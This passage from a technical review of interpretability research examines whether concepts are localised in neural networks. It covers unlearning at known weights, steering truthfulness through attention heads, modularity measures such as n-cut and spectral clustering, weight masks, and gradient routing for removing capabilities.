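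The findings of Guo and colleagues are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, although Guo and colleagues present theirs as a reply. Both groups found causal tracing a poor guide to where to edit. Guo and colleagues add that a different localisation method can help, but that its benefit may not appear until someone asks the question in a new format or retrains the model.

### Removing knowledge from known weights

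In these experiments, nobody knew for certain where the model had stored a fact. Two groups removed this uncertainty by training a model to learn new facts in weights they had chosen beforehand. They then tried to make the model forget those facts, and reached opposite conclusions about whether location matters.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, used questions and answers about fictitious authors. They worked with value vectors, each of which is the set of weights through which one MLP neuron writes to the residual stream. Their procedure was:

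1. Fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo2-7B on the 90% of the questions it should remember, updating all the weights.
2. Pick 10% of the value vectors at random and train the model on the remaining questions, updating only those vectors.
3. Make the model forget those remaining questions by updating either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

Each attempt received a score for how well the model forgot the target answers while keeping the others, measured throughout the process, with higher scores being better. Knowing the right vectors made no reliable difference. For one standard unlearning method on Llama, the score was 0.619 at the correct vectors and 0.625 at the random ones. Across four methods and both models, every p-value was above 0.3. Three existing methods for finding the right vectors also scored worse than a random choice.

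In the random condition, the vectors that learned the target answers stay frozen, so they are unchanged at the end. An equally good score therefore shows that the tester can suppress the answers from elsewhere in the network, and that this measure doesn't distinguish suppression from erasure. Lee and colleagues also looked inside the network, training each region to reproduce the MLP outputs of a model that had never seen the target answers. The random vectors did this about as well as the correct ones. But matching those outputs on the training questions doesn't show how quickly the answers would return after retraining.

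In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested whether forgotten information comes back. They taught models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group could update only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. The models then had to forget three groups and remember the other three.

The researchers measured how precisely each unlearning method targeted the weights that held the unwanted details, using the probability that a weight from the right region has a higher change score than a weight from outside it. A result of 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, a method that was told the right weights scored 0.915, as expected, since it could change only those weights. The best existing method scored 0.515, even though it made the model forget almost as well.

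Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the details by fine-tuning each model on personal data about other people and then prompting it up to 200 times for each forgotten person. The informed method leaked the fewest email addresses. But the best existing method resisted the attack equally well for phone numbers and driver's licences, and another method leaked no phone numbers in the larger model.

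These results suggest that changing the right weights makes forgetting more durable, but the informed method also used a different training objective and could change only a small share of the weights. Either difference might have helped. A cleaner test would apply the same objective to an equally large set of random weights, as Lee and colleagues did, and then attack both models as Boglioni and colleagues did. If the details returned faster after unlearning at the random weights, the difference would be due to location.

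For the forty biology neurons, then, a tester who wants to delete the knowledge should compare regions both before and after retraining. Immediately after the edit, a model that no longer contains the biology knowledge can look the same as one that still contains it but doesn't use it in its answers.

### Steering truthfulness through sixteen heads

The opposite inference is that if an edit succeeds, the edited region holds the concept. Wang and Veitch tested this inference with inference-time intervention, which makes a language model more truthful by changing the outputs of a few attention heads.

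They used Alpaca-7B and 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. For each of the model's 1,024 heads, they trained a probe to distinguish truthful answers from untruthful ones, and they selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. In each selected head, they found the direction u from the average activation for untruthful answers to the average for truthful ones. They then added

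ασu

to the head's output at every new token, where σ is the normal spread of activations along u and α sets the strength. Judge models rated the answers for truthfulness and informativeness, and the final score multiplied the two ratings, so a model couldn't do well by refusing to commit itself.

Steering the selected heads worked far better than steering random sets of 16 heads, most of which had little noticeable effect. A comparison with 16 of these matched random sets gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. By the usual standards, this is excellent evidence that the selected heads are special.

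Wang and Veitch noticed that the comparison was unfair because the activations used to select the heads also supplied the steering directions. In a head where a probe can barely separate truthful from untruthful answers, the estimated direction may be mostly noise. The random heads could therefore have failed because of poor edits rather than their location.

### Finding the best edit at a given place

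A fair comparison gives every region the best edit that is possible there. Wang and Veitch searched for it by training on pairs of answers to the same question, one truthful (y⁺) and one untruthful (y⁻). For each pair they minimised

[ ln( (π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) / (π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ) − 1/(2τ) ]²,

where π is the edited model's probability for an answer and π₀ the original model's. The logarithm measures how far the edit has shifted the odds towards the truthful answer, and τ sets a target for that shift. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so training aims to multiply the odds by e⁵, or about 148. Because the loss grows on either side of the target, training has no reason to keep pushing the model further from its original behaviour.

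The edit also has to stay within the chosen heads. An attention layer joins the outputs of its 32 heads into one long vector o and multiplies it by a matrix W before adding the result to the residual stream. A rank-one change to W, the same form of change that ROME makes to an MLP, gives

(W + baᵀ)o = Wo + (a·o)b.

This adds the vector b with a strength a·o that varies with the input. Since b can point anywhere in the residual stream, it doesn't belong to any particular head. Wang and Veitch therefore replaced b with Wb, which splits into one piece for each head:

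added vector = (a·o) × Σ W_h b_h, summed over heads h.

Setting b_h to zero for every other head restricts the edit to directions that the chosen heads can write.

These optimised edits worked much better than simple steering. At the 16 selected heads, they made the model about as truthful and informative as training the output matrices of all the attention layers did. But they often worked just as well at the random sets of heads, including those that had failed before.

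Sixteen heads might give the optimiser too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch repeated the search on 24 single heads chosen at random. Five of them matched the result of training every layer, and none of the five had an accurate probe. A researcher who tried only one of those five could have reported near-perfect control of truthfulness from a single head out of 1,024.

### How much a successful edit should change your mind

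An edit supports a location only to the extent that it would have been less likely to succeed elsewhere. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds after the edit = odds before × P(success if the concept is there) / P(success if it is not).

Suppose an edit at the correct head always works, and edits at other heads work 5 times in 24. A successful edit then multiplies the odds that the edited head is the correct one by 4.8. If a tester believes that exactly one of the 1,024 heads encodes truthfulness and picks one at random, a success raises the probability that it is the correct head from about 0.1% to 0.5%. If other evidence had already put that probability at 50%, a success raises it to 83%. Because only 24 heads were sampled, the true success rate at other heads could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 42%, so the multiplier could be anywhere from 2.4 to 14. For sets of 16 heads, the multiplier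 is close to 1 because random sets often did as well as the selected one.

Wang and Veitch's experiment doesn't establish whether truthfulness is localisable. They suggest, on the narrowest reading of their results, that it does not appear to be. But an edit at a random head may override the model's usual way of deciding what to say, just as a ROME edit can override facts in other layers, so the unedited model could still rely mainly on the 16 selected heads. The experiment does show that successful edits at those heads are no reason to think it does.

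It's also too early to dismiss the large difference under simple steering. That method amplifies a difference that already exists between truthful and untruthful answers, and later layers responded more when it was applied to the selected heads. This could reflect the model's normal processing, or only that the directions estimated for the other heads were noisy. A tester could find out by comparing the selected heads with others whose probes are nearly as accurate, or by estimating the directions from much more data. Wang and Veitch found that the selected heads kept a slight advantage in multiple-choice accuracy even with optimised edits. They suggest that those heads might influence what the model "knows" more than what it writes, but caution that this is not rigorous evidence of location.

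### Why the optimiser's freedom matters

An optimiser with enough freedom can build a new mechanism in a region instead of using one that is already there. Wang and Veitch restricted b, which determines what their edit writes, but not a, which determines when and how strongly it writes. The product a·o covers all 32 heads in the layer, so an edit "at" one head can respond to information from the other 31, perhaps including heads that do track truthfulness. For a single head, the optimiser chooses 128 numbers in b and 4,096 in a.

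A successful edit at a head is still weak evidence that the concept is located there. But we don't know whether the edits at the five random heads would have worked with a constant strength, or with a strength computed only from the head's own output. Wang and Veitch mention the constant-strength version and explain that they wanted the best possible edit. The more restricted versions would be better tests of location, because their success would depend less on the rest of the layer.

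Different edits accordingly support different conclusions:

| Edit | What the tester or optimiser can choose | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the region's activity from another input | Which input to copy from | Activity that occurs naturally there can change the behaviour |
| Add a fixed vector | Its direction and size | Later layers respond to some vector written there |
| Add a vector whose strength depends on the input | Also when to add it | The same, although the edit itself may be detecting the concept |
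| Retrain the region's weights | Potentially thousands or millions of numbers | The region can learn to produce the behaviour |

Copying activity is the most informative test of what the trained network already does, though the problems with unnatural states and correlated concepts described earlier still apply. Retraining is the least informative test of this, but it is the right one if the only question is where a model is easiest to change.

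Suppose the tester optimises an edit at the forty biology neurons and it works, while equally well-optimised edits at matched random sets all fail. This would be evidence that the forty are an unusual place to intervene, but they might be unusual for a reason other than biology. The random sets should therefore match them in general influence as well as size, as in the ablation test. The tester should also optimise edits towards law or chemistry at the forty neurons. If those work equally well, the neurons are a good place to control subject matter in general.

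Even if the forty neurons clearly outperformed the alternatives, that would support only the claim that they are sufficient, so the removal and retraining tests would still be necessary.

The comparison is reliable only if the edits to the random sets are well tuned. Wang and Veitch used a learning rate of 0.0001 for all heads, 0.0005 for 16 heads and 0.002 for single heads, because they found that smaller regions benefit from higher rates. If they had tuned the settings for one region and reused them everywhere, some edits might have failed just because the settings were wrong. The tester should therefore give each random set the same search over settings, choose the best edit on some texts and measure its success on others.

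## Measuring whether a network divides into modules

The tests so far begin with a region that someone has already proposed. A tester can instead begin by checking whether the network divides into modules, which are groups of neurons that interact strongly with one another and weakly with everything else. If the network divided cleanly, the modules would give the tester a short list of places to look for a concept, and the tester could find them without choosing a concept first.

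### Turning a network into a graph

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) represents a network as a graph, which is a set of points joined by edges. Each neuron is a point, and edges join neurons in adjacent layers. The strength of an edge is the absolute value of the weight between its two neurons. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, each point is a channel (the output of one filter over the whole image). The graph leaves out the activations and the sign of each weight, so a connection that excites a neuron looks the same as one that suppresses it.

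A neuron's degree is the total strength of its edges. The normalized cut, or n-cut, scores a division of the graph into groups:

n-cut = Σ (strength of edges leaving the group / total degree in the group), summed over groups.

Suppose four neurons are connected by edges 1–2 and 3–4, with strength 4 each, and edge 2–3, with strength 1. Their degrees are 4, 5, 5 and 4.

| Groups | Calculation | n-cut |
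|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 1/9 + 1/9 | 2/9 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 9/9 + 9/9 | 2 |

A lower n-cut is better, so the first division is much better than the second. Suppose we pick a group at random, then pick one of its edge ends with a chance proportional to the edge's strength. The n-cut divided by the number of groups is the probability that this edge leads out of the group, which is 1/9 for the first division and 1 for the second.

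Neurons 1 and 3 could form one layer of a network, and neurons 2 and 4 the next. The second division then splits the network by layer, which always gives the worst possible score because every edge joins two different layers. A group can score well only if it spans several layers. The forty neurons that supposedly encode biology all sit in one MLP block, so the graph has no edges between them. As a group they would score 1, the worst value for a single group, even if they did nothing but encode biology.

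### Finding the groups

Checking every possible division would take far too long, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which solves an easier approximate problem:

1. Put the edge strengths in a matrix A and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D, and compute L = D⁻¹(D − A).
2. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector here is a list with one number per neuron that L multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue.
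3. Give each neuron k coordinates, namely its entries in those eigenvectors.
4. Sort the neurons into k groups whose coordinates lie close together.

For the four neurons, the first two eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 0, and (1, 0.8, −0.8, −1), with eigenvalue 0.2. The first has the same value for every neuron, but the second is positive for neurons 1 and 2 and negative for neurons 3 and 4. Without the edge between neurons 2 and 3, the second eigenvalue would also be 0. A small second eigenvalue therefore means that the network is easy to split.

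Newman's modularity, Q, is another common score, and here higher is better:

Q = Σ [ share of all edge strength inside the group − (share of all degree in the group)² ], summed over groups.

The squared term is a random baseline, the share of edge strength that would fall inside the group if each neuron kept its degree but its edges connected to random neurons. In the example, {1, 2} contains 4/9 of the edge strength and half of the degree, so it contributes 4/9 − 1/4. The two groups together give Q = 7/18, or about 0.39. Dividing the neurons into {1, 3} and {2, 4} instead gives Q = −0.5.

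### Which networks are clusterable

Filan and colleagues call a network absolutely clusterable if its n-cut is low. A few strong weights among many weak ones can produce a low n-cut by accident, so they also measure relative clusterability. They shuffle the weights within each layer 50 times, cluster each shuffled network, and check whether the trained network has a lower n-cut than the shuffled ones.

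The table gives some of the results with 12 groups, and each row is an average over five networks. The MLPs here are complete networks of fully connected layers, trained to read handwritten digits. VGG is a larger convolutional network, trained on small photographs. Pruning gradually removes 90% of the weights while training continues, and an L1 penalty pushes weights towards zero.

| Network | Training | n-cut | n-cut after shuffling | Beat all 50 shuffles |
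|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Standard | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP | Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP | Dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP | L1 penalty and pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits | Pruning | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG | Standard | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG | Dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Untrained MLPs had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, so most of the training methods made the MLPs more clusterable. But the trained networks are still far from dividing into separate groups. Even with dropout and pruning, about 70% (8.35/12) of the edge strength in a typical group of the MLP leads out of that group.

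Six large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were also relatively clusterable. Five were more clusterable than all 100 of their shuffled versions, and judging by its p-value, the sixth was matched by one. The margins were sometimes tiny: ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125, compared with 4.185 after shuffling. That difference is statistically convincing only because the shuffled networks hardly varied. Shuffling ResNet-50's weights would preserve almost all of its absolute clusterability.

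The n-cut can also be misleading. Some networks trained with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, had n-cuts near zero because a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues judged that these values didn't reflect the bulk of the network and retrained until the n-cut was well above zero. The results also depend on how many groups the network is divided into. With four groups, 37 of 40 pruned MLPs had lower n-cuts than all 320 of their shuffled versions, but with two groups none did.

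If all the neurons belong to one group, the formula for Q gives 1 − 1 = 0 however they are connected, so Q can't distinguish a single tightly knit module from a network with no structure. Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, found that a version of this score also fails when every neuron belongs in a group of its own. They added a separate test for these two cases and set its threshold at −0.2 for logic tasks and −0.3 for digits.

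### Why wiring is weak evidence about function

There is some evidence that clusters reflect the task. Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on images that each contained two digits side by side. When the network had to add two different digits, it could process each half separately, and all five pruned networks were more clustered than their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.72. When both halves showed the same digit, only three of the five were more clustered, and the average margin was 0.11.

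However, networks also become clusterable when there is nothing meaningful to learn. Filan and colleagues trained ten MLPs, without dropout, to memorise random labels for 3,000 images of random pixels. All ten were more clusterable than their shuffled versions, and their average n-cut was 8.75, slightly better (lower) than the 8.88 of comparable networks trained on real digits. MLPs trained on 60,000 such images, too many to memorise, were not relatively clusterable. Clusterability therefore seems to come with successful learning, whether or not the data contain nameable concepts.

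A network's graph can also change while the function it computes stays the same. Many neurons output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the strength of the graph's edges but not the network's outputs. Filan and colleagues had to fix the scale of the weights before they could train networks for clusterability.

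Patil and colleagues looked for the opposite failure, in which a task has separate parts but the network's wiring does not. In one task, two outputs depended only on inputs 1 and 2, and two others only on inputs 3 and 4. They trained nine networks of different sizes to perfect accuracy. For each input and output, they multiplied the absolute weights along every connecting path and summed the products. Paths between unrelated inputs and outputs were significantly weaker than those between related ones in the three networks with one hidden layer, but not in the six deeper ones. Each comparison had only four input-output pairs on each side, so it could have missed a modest difference. An unrelated input can also have strong paths to an output without affecting it, for instance because positive and negative contributions cancel.

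Patil and colleagues made the separation visible by pruning as many neurons, and then as many weights, as they could without losing accuracy. On a task that asked for the labels of two digits, 33 of 36 pruned networks divided into two completely separate modules. On a harder task, where the outputs combined information from both digits, the middle layers rarely separated. These results describe the pruned networks, so a tester who prunes a model to find its modules has to show that the original model does the computation in the same way.

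A network wired as separate modules may still not develop specialised parts. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built networks from two dense halves that had to communicate to solve a task. The halves specialised only when very few connections joined them. With even a moderate number of connections, three measures of specialisation all showed that the functions of the two halves were entangled.

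### Testing what the groups do

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, divided networks into groups of neurons by spectral clustering, split each group by layer, and compared each piece with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer. A piece is important if ablating it, by zeroing its weights, lowers accuracy a lot. It is coherent if its neurons respond to related features of the input, or if ablating it lowers accuracy on some classes of image much more than on others.

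They summarised the comparisons in two ways. The Fisher statistic averages −ln(p), where p is a piece's percentile among the random sets. It should be about 0.98 if the pieces are like random sets, and it rises when unusually many pieces rank near the top. The effect measure is the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is the score of a piece and μ is the average score of its random sets, so 1 means no difference. These are the results for pieces found from the weights of the whole network:

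| Network | Importance, Fisher statistic | Importance, effect | Difference between classes, effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, small photographs | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Clustering found more highly important pieces than chance would explain, but the typical piece was often less important than a random set. In the VGG trained on small photographs, the effect of 0.68 means that the typical piece did roughly half the damage of a random set. Hod and colleagues count the result as a success because they want to screen for pieces worth studying, but it is a poor basis for assuming that any particular piece matters.

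The last column gives the least support to the idea of a "dog module". Removing a piece devoted to dogs should harm dogs more than other classes. But in all 20 combinations of network and clustering method that Hod and colleagues tested this way, the damage from removing a piece differed less between classes, on average, than the damage from removing a random set. This was true even in VGG-16, where removing a piece did more total damage than removing a random set.

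Hod and colleagues found better evidence of coherence by generating an image to excite all the neurons in a piece at once. In VGG-16, the neurons in a piece responded to such an image somewhat more strongly than random sets did (effects of 1.04 to 1.08, depending on the clustering method). In the VGG trained on small photographs, the effect reached 1.38 when they clustered neurons by correlated activity. That result is partly circular, since neurons that tend to be active together are easy to excite with one image. Hod and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't identify what task a piece performs.

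### Grouping neurons by inputs or by effects

A tester can instead group neurons by the similarity of what they do, rather than by their wiring. "Similar" can reasonably mean at least two things, such as being activated by the same inputs or having the same effect on the output. For example, one neuron might respond to Latin names and another to laboratory vocabulary, while both make the model continue the text as though it were about biology.

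*Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) compared the two meanings in 249 small networks that read digits. Its "upstream" measures score two neurons as similar if their activations vary together or if they are sensitive to the same changes in the input. Its "downstream" measures compare how the two neurons affect the outputs, or how their effects on the error depend on each other. For each of eight measures, Lange and colleagues searched for the groups of neurons that maximised Q.

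The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about which neurons belonged together, as did the downstream measures, but the two types agreed little with each other. Untrained networks already showed the same split, and training reduced it only slightly. Upstream similarity concerns the information that makes a concept readable, while downstream similarity is closer to what patching and ablation measure. A group of neurons that looks like a module for reading a concept may therefore not be a module for acting on it. The networks had only two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, so larger models might behave differently.

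Lange and colleagues also expected dropout to spread functions out and lower Q, but it raised Q more than any other method they tried and hardly changed the number of groups. They attribute the increase to dropout making the neurons within a group near-copies of one another, so that the network still works without any one of them. Because a high Q can indicate this redundancy, a tester should ablate such a group as a whole.

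### Finding modules among the weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, object to grouping neurons at all. They compare neurons to wires that carry information, while the weights do the computing. Two functions can share a neuron without sharing any of the weights that matter. Their method therefore looks for the weights that a particular function needs:

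1. Train the network on the whole task and freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight a switch that either keeps it or sets it to zero. Train the switches on one part of the task, with a penalty that favours switching weights off.
3. Test the surviving weights, called the mask, on every part of the task. Then do the same with only the weights that the mask removed.

The last step shows whether the rest of the network still works without those weights. In one experiment, a recurrent network (one that processes its input in repeated steps) learned to compute both a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

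| Weights kept | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except that mask | 2% | 100% |

The network had learned addition twice, in almost entirely separate weights. An ordinary feedforward network gave similar results, with 20% and 94% in the last row. Whether the concept is in one place depends on how it is defined, because "the sum of a and b" is in one place but "how to add" is in two. Removing addition using only examples of a + b would leave the other copy untouched.

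Csordás and colleagues found that how much two functions shared weights depended more on whether they used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they were alike. When addition and multiplication used the same input and output neurons, they shared many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in between. The researchers also tested a transformer that translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions. Masks trained on some combinations of commands removed weights that the model needed for other combinations, even though all the combinations followed the same rules.

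On a collection of small photographs, the masks also picked out weights that mattered mainly for one class. Removing the weights needed only for aeroplanes made the network mistake aeroplanes for birds and ships, but reduced accuracy on the other classes only slightly. Hod and colleagues found no such class-specific effect when they removed groups of neurons, using the same collection. The networks were different, but the contrast fits the argument that studying neurons can miss a division among the weights.

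A mask is still found by an optimiser that chooses whether to keep each weight, so the weights it keeps might perform the function in a way that the full network never did. Testing the other weights reduces this worry because the result doesn't depend on what the kept weights can do alone. As with learned directions, repeating the search on a network with randomised weights is a useful control.

### From a module to a concept

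The n-cut and Q are calculated without reference to biology, digits or any other concept, so a high score cannot identify what a module holds. Clustering can add independent evidence about where a region's boundaries lie. Suppose the tester clusters the 3,000 neurons in the MLP block by their activity on ordinary text, without using any biology labels, and one of the resulting groups contains 300 neurons. If forty neurons were picked at random, about four would be in that group. If 35 of the forty biology neurons are in it, they very probably belong together.

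This result would also mean that the region in the original claim may be too small, because the other 265 neurons in the group behave similarly to the forty. The tester should therefore run the removal and swapping tests on the whole group. Those tests would still be needed to show whether the group encodes biology, Latin names or textbook style.

If the forty neurons are scattered across many groups instead, the claim may still be right. The neurons might share an effect on the output but respond to different inputs, as in Lange and colleagues' comparison. A network that separates its concepts along different directions, each involving thousands of neurons, could also have a low modularity score.

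### Training a network to be modular

Since ordinary training produces only weak modules, Filan and colleagues tried to encourage stronger ones by penalizing the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of L. Lowering these eigenvalues makes the network easier to split. They tested the penalty on small MLPs trained on shrunken images of digits. After pruning, it lowered the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51 and raised the number of networks with a lower n-cut than all their shuffled versions from 4 of 10 to 7 of 10.

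They describe the loss of accuracy as small, but accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%, which means the networks made over 50% more mistakes. Without pruning, accuracy did not fall, but the penalised networks were less clusterable on average than shuffled versions of themselves (8.93 compared with 8.14). The penalty had changed the distribution of weights so that almost any arrangement of them would have been easier to cut.

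A method that needed less computation worked better in MLPs. Before training, Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags. They then multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and the weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. After training and pruning on digits, the average n-cut was 5.75, compared with 8.88 under standard initialisation, and accuracy was practically the same. The method had a much smaller effect on convolutional networks. The initial weights favoured these random groups before the network had seen any data, so a tester who later found the groups would be right to call them modules but would have no reason yet to think that they matched concepts.

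Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, report that a newer penalty, which concentrates weights within chosen groups, also lowers accuracy and doesn't reliably make the groups specialise. They leave the weights alone and make the groups compete for inputs instead. They divide a layer of an image classifier into modules, and for each image they keep only the module with the strongest activity E and set the others to zero. Module k's share of the competition is

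q_k = exp(E_k/τ) / Σ exp(E_j/τ), summed over all modules j,

where τ controls how sharply the strongest module wins. Training then minimises

classification error + α [ average of H(q) over images − H(average of q over images) ].

H is the entropy, which is low when one module dominates and high when all the shares are equal. The first term in the brackets therefore rewards having one module dominate for each image. The second rewards using all the modules across many images, since otherwise the same module could dominate every time. The competition never uses the class labels, although the classification error does.

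On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. This is a much better balance between accuracy and modularity than the eigenvalue penalty achieved, although the result comes from a small convolutional network.

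A module can also look specialised without being able to work alone. Rossigneux and Haroun trained one version of the network with every module active throughout. Its modules still developed preferences for particular classes, but they had come to rely on one another, so the network could not run properly with only the preferred module switched on. An association between a module and a class, like a successful probe, therefore does not show that the module can recognise the class on its own.

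Even in the successful version, this doesn't show that a concept is located only in its preferred module. The convolutional layers before the modules remain undivided, and they must already carry the information that sends dogs to one module and vehicles to another. A tester could switch off the preferred module, let the next strongest take over, and measure accuracy on dogs before and after brief retraining. The competition also determines which module handles which category during training, whereas gradient routing lets the designer choose before training starts.

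## Testing a region that training was designed to fill

Most of the tests so far concern regions that someone proposed after training. With gradient routing, a designer could instead set aside forty neurons before training and let texts labelled as biology change only those neurons' weights. The tester then knows where biology should be, and has to find out how much of it ended up elsewhere.

### How gradient routing restricts learning

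During ordinary training, a program measures the error in the network's output (the loss) and works backwards through the layers to calculate a gradient for each weight, which determines how that weight changes. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying these gradients by factors that depend on the training example. For a component v and a training example i, the rule is

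routed gradient at v = Σ αᵢ(v,u) × routed gradient at u × ∂u/∂v, summed over every component u that takes v as an input.

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If an α is 0, no learning signal passes back from u to v on that example. The factors do not affect the output, so the whole network still helps to predict every text.

In practice the designer masks only a few layers. If a is a neuron's activation and m is its mask value, the program passes on

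m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a),

where "stop" means treating the value as a constant when calculating gradients. The sum always equals a, but the gradient that flows back through it is m times its usual size. On a biology text, the forty neurons would have m = 1 and the other neurons in their layer would have m = 0. On any other text, every neuron would have m = 1.

To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues add neurons to a network, train it from scratch with the target text routed to those neurons, and delete them. A few steps of training on other text then repair some of the general damage.

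Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. Masking activations also changes the gradients that reach earlier layers, and it still lets the target text update the weights through which the masked neurons write to the residual stream. SGTM instead calculates every gradient normally and then discards those for weights outside the region. The region runs through all the layers, typically with one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 MLP neurons in each. The training data fall into three groups:

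| Training text | While computing the output | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Whole network active | Only the region |
| Unlabelled | Whole network active | All |
| Labelled as other subjects | Region set to zero | All except the region |

The unlabelled group includes any target texts that the labels missed. Training with the region set to zero prepares the rest of the network to work without it.

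### Absorption

In practice, some biology texts will always go unlabelled. If the designer filters out only the labelled ones, the network still learns biology from the rest. Cloud and colleagues found signs that what a network learns from related but unlabelled data also ends up in the routed region, an effect they call absorption. They suggest that training on labelled texts creates features in the region that also help the network predict unlabelled texts, leaving little error to drive the same learning elsewhere.

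For example, suppose the correct output is 1, the region already contributes r = 0.9, and the rest of the network contributes w = 0. If the loss is ½(1 − r − w)², its gradient with respect to w has size 0.1, whereas it would be 1 if the region contributed nothing. If both parts then learn at the same speed, r ends at 0.95 and w at 0.05, which is the leakage. Removing the region would take away 95% of the output, even though training on the unlabelled text could change both parts.

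Cloud and colleagues compared routing with DEMix, a design that sends each text through one of two separate modules. They tried to remove a small children's-story model's ability to predict stories that mention trees or forests. When the labels missed some of these stories, deleting the DEMix module meant for such stories didn't make the model worse at predicting them, but deleting the routed neurons did. This fits the idea of absorption, because a DEMix module can't use features in the other module. However, the remaining DEMix module had trained on far more text, so the comparison doesn't isolate absorption as the cause.

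Absorption can also fill a region with more than the designer intended. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that coordinate also included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", with "Japan" and "China" further down the list. Changing the coordinate steered the model towards writing about California and about states in general, so the coordinate was not specific to California.

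### Reading the concept outside the region

The most direct way to look for leakage is to train a decoder on everything except the region. Cloud and colleagues did this with a small network that compresses a picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and reconstructs the picture from them. They routed digits 0–4 to one half of the numbers and digits 5–9 to the other half. They also trained a new decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from the second half alone, without letting its training change the encoding. The table gives that decoder's average error per pixel. The penalties push the 32 numbers towards zero and, in the first two rows, reduce how much the two halves vary together.

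| Training of the encoding | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| All digits, routed, with penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| All digits, not routed, with penalties | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| All digits, routed, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Only 5–9, not routed, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Only 5–9, not routed, stronger push towards zero omitted, mild push kept | 0.27 | 0.11 |

With routing and penalties, the decoder produced almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4, so the second half carried very little information about those digits. Both routing and penalties were necessary when the network trained on all ten digits.

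The network that trained only on 5–9 without penalties had never seen digits 0–4, yet a decoder could reconstruct them from its encoding as accurately as 5–9. Readable information outside a region therefore doesn't prove that learning leaked there, because general features such as strokes and curves may be enough to reconstruct a digit. In the third row, the decoder failed on every digit. A tester who checked only 0–4 would have mistaken this for a clean separation, so the test should also check that the decoder can reconstruct the digits its half is supposed to contain.

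Even a clean result doesn't show how quickly further training could put digits 0–4 back into the second half.

### Removing the region

The tester can also delete the region and compare the loss on target text with the loss on other text. For the children's stories, Cloud and colleagues included a control model with the same extra neurons but no routing. Deleting those neurons from the control model had almost no effect, so the damage in the routed model came from the routing.

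Some of that damage was general. Given an opening about an oak tree, the ablated model wrote broken sentences. A model that had never trained on tree stories wrote fluently, but in one story it treated the oak tree as a character called Bob who goes shopping for thread. Both models would have a high loss on tree stories, but only the second behaves as though it never learned about trees.

A larger experiment on virology shows how difficult the losses can be to interpret. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. They then:

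1. set those neurons to zero;
2. trained the model for 32 steps on general educational web text, to repair the damage;
3. trained it for up to 20 steps on two virology documents, and recorded the lowest loss.

| Text | Loss before removal | Change after removal | Change after repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.596 | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| Virology, excluding the 20 tokens | 2.567 | +1.638 | +0.171 |
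| General web text | 2.925 | +1.939 | +0.032 |

Removal alone damaged general text more than virology (1.939 versus 1.687, a difference of 0.252), which suggests that the network uses the region for all text. The damage to virology was greater only after the retraining, by 0.150.

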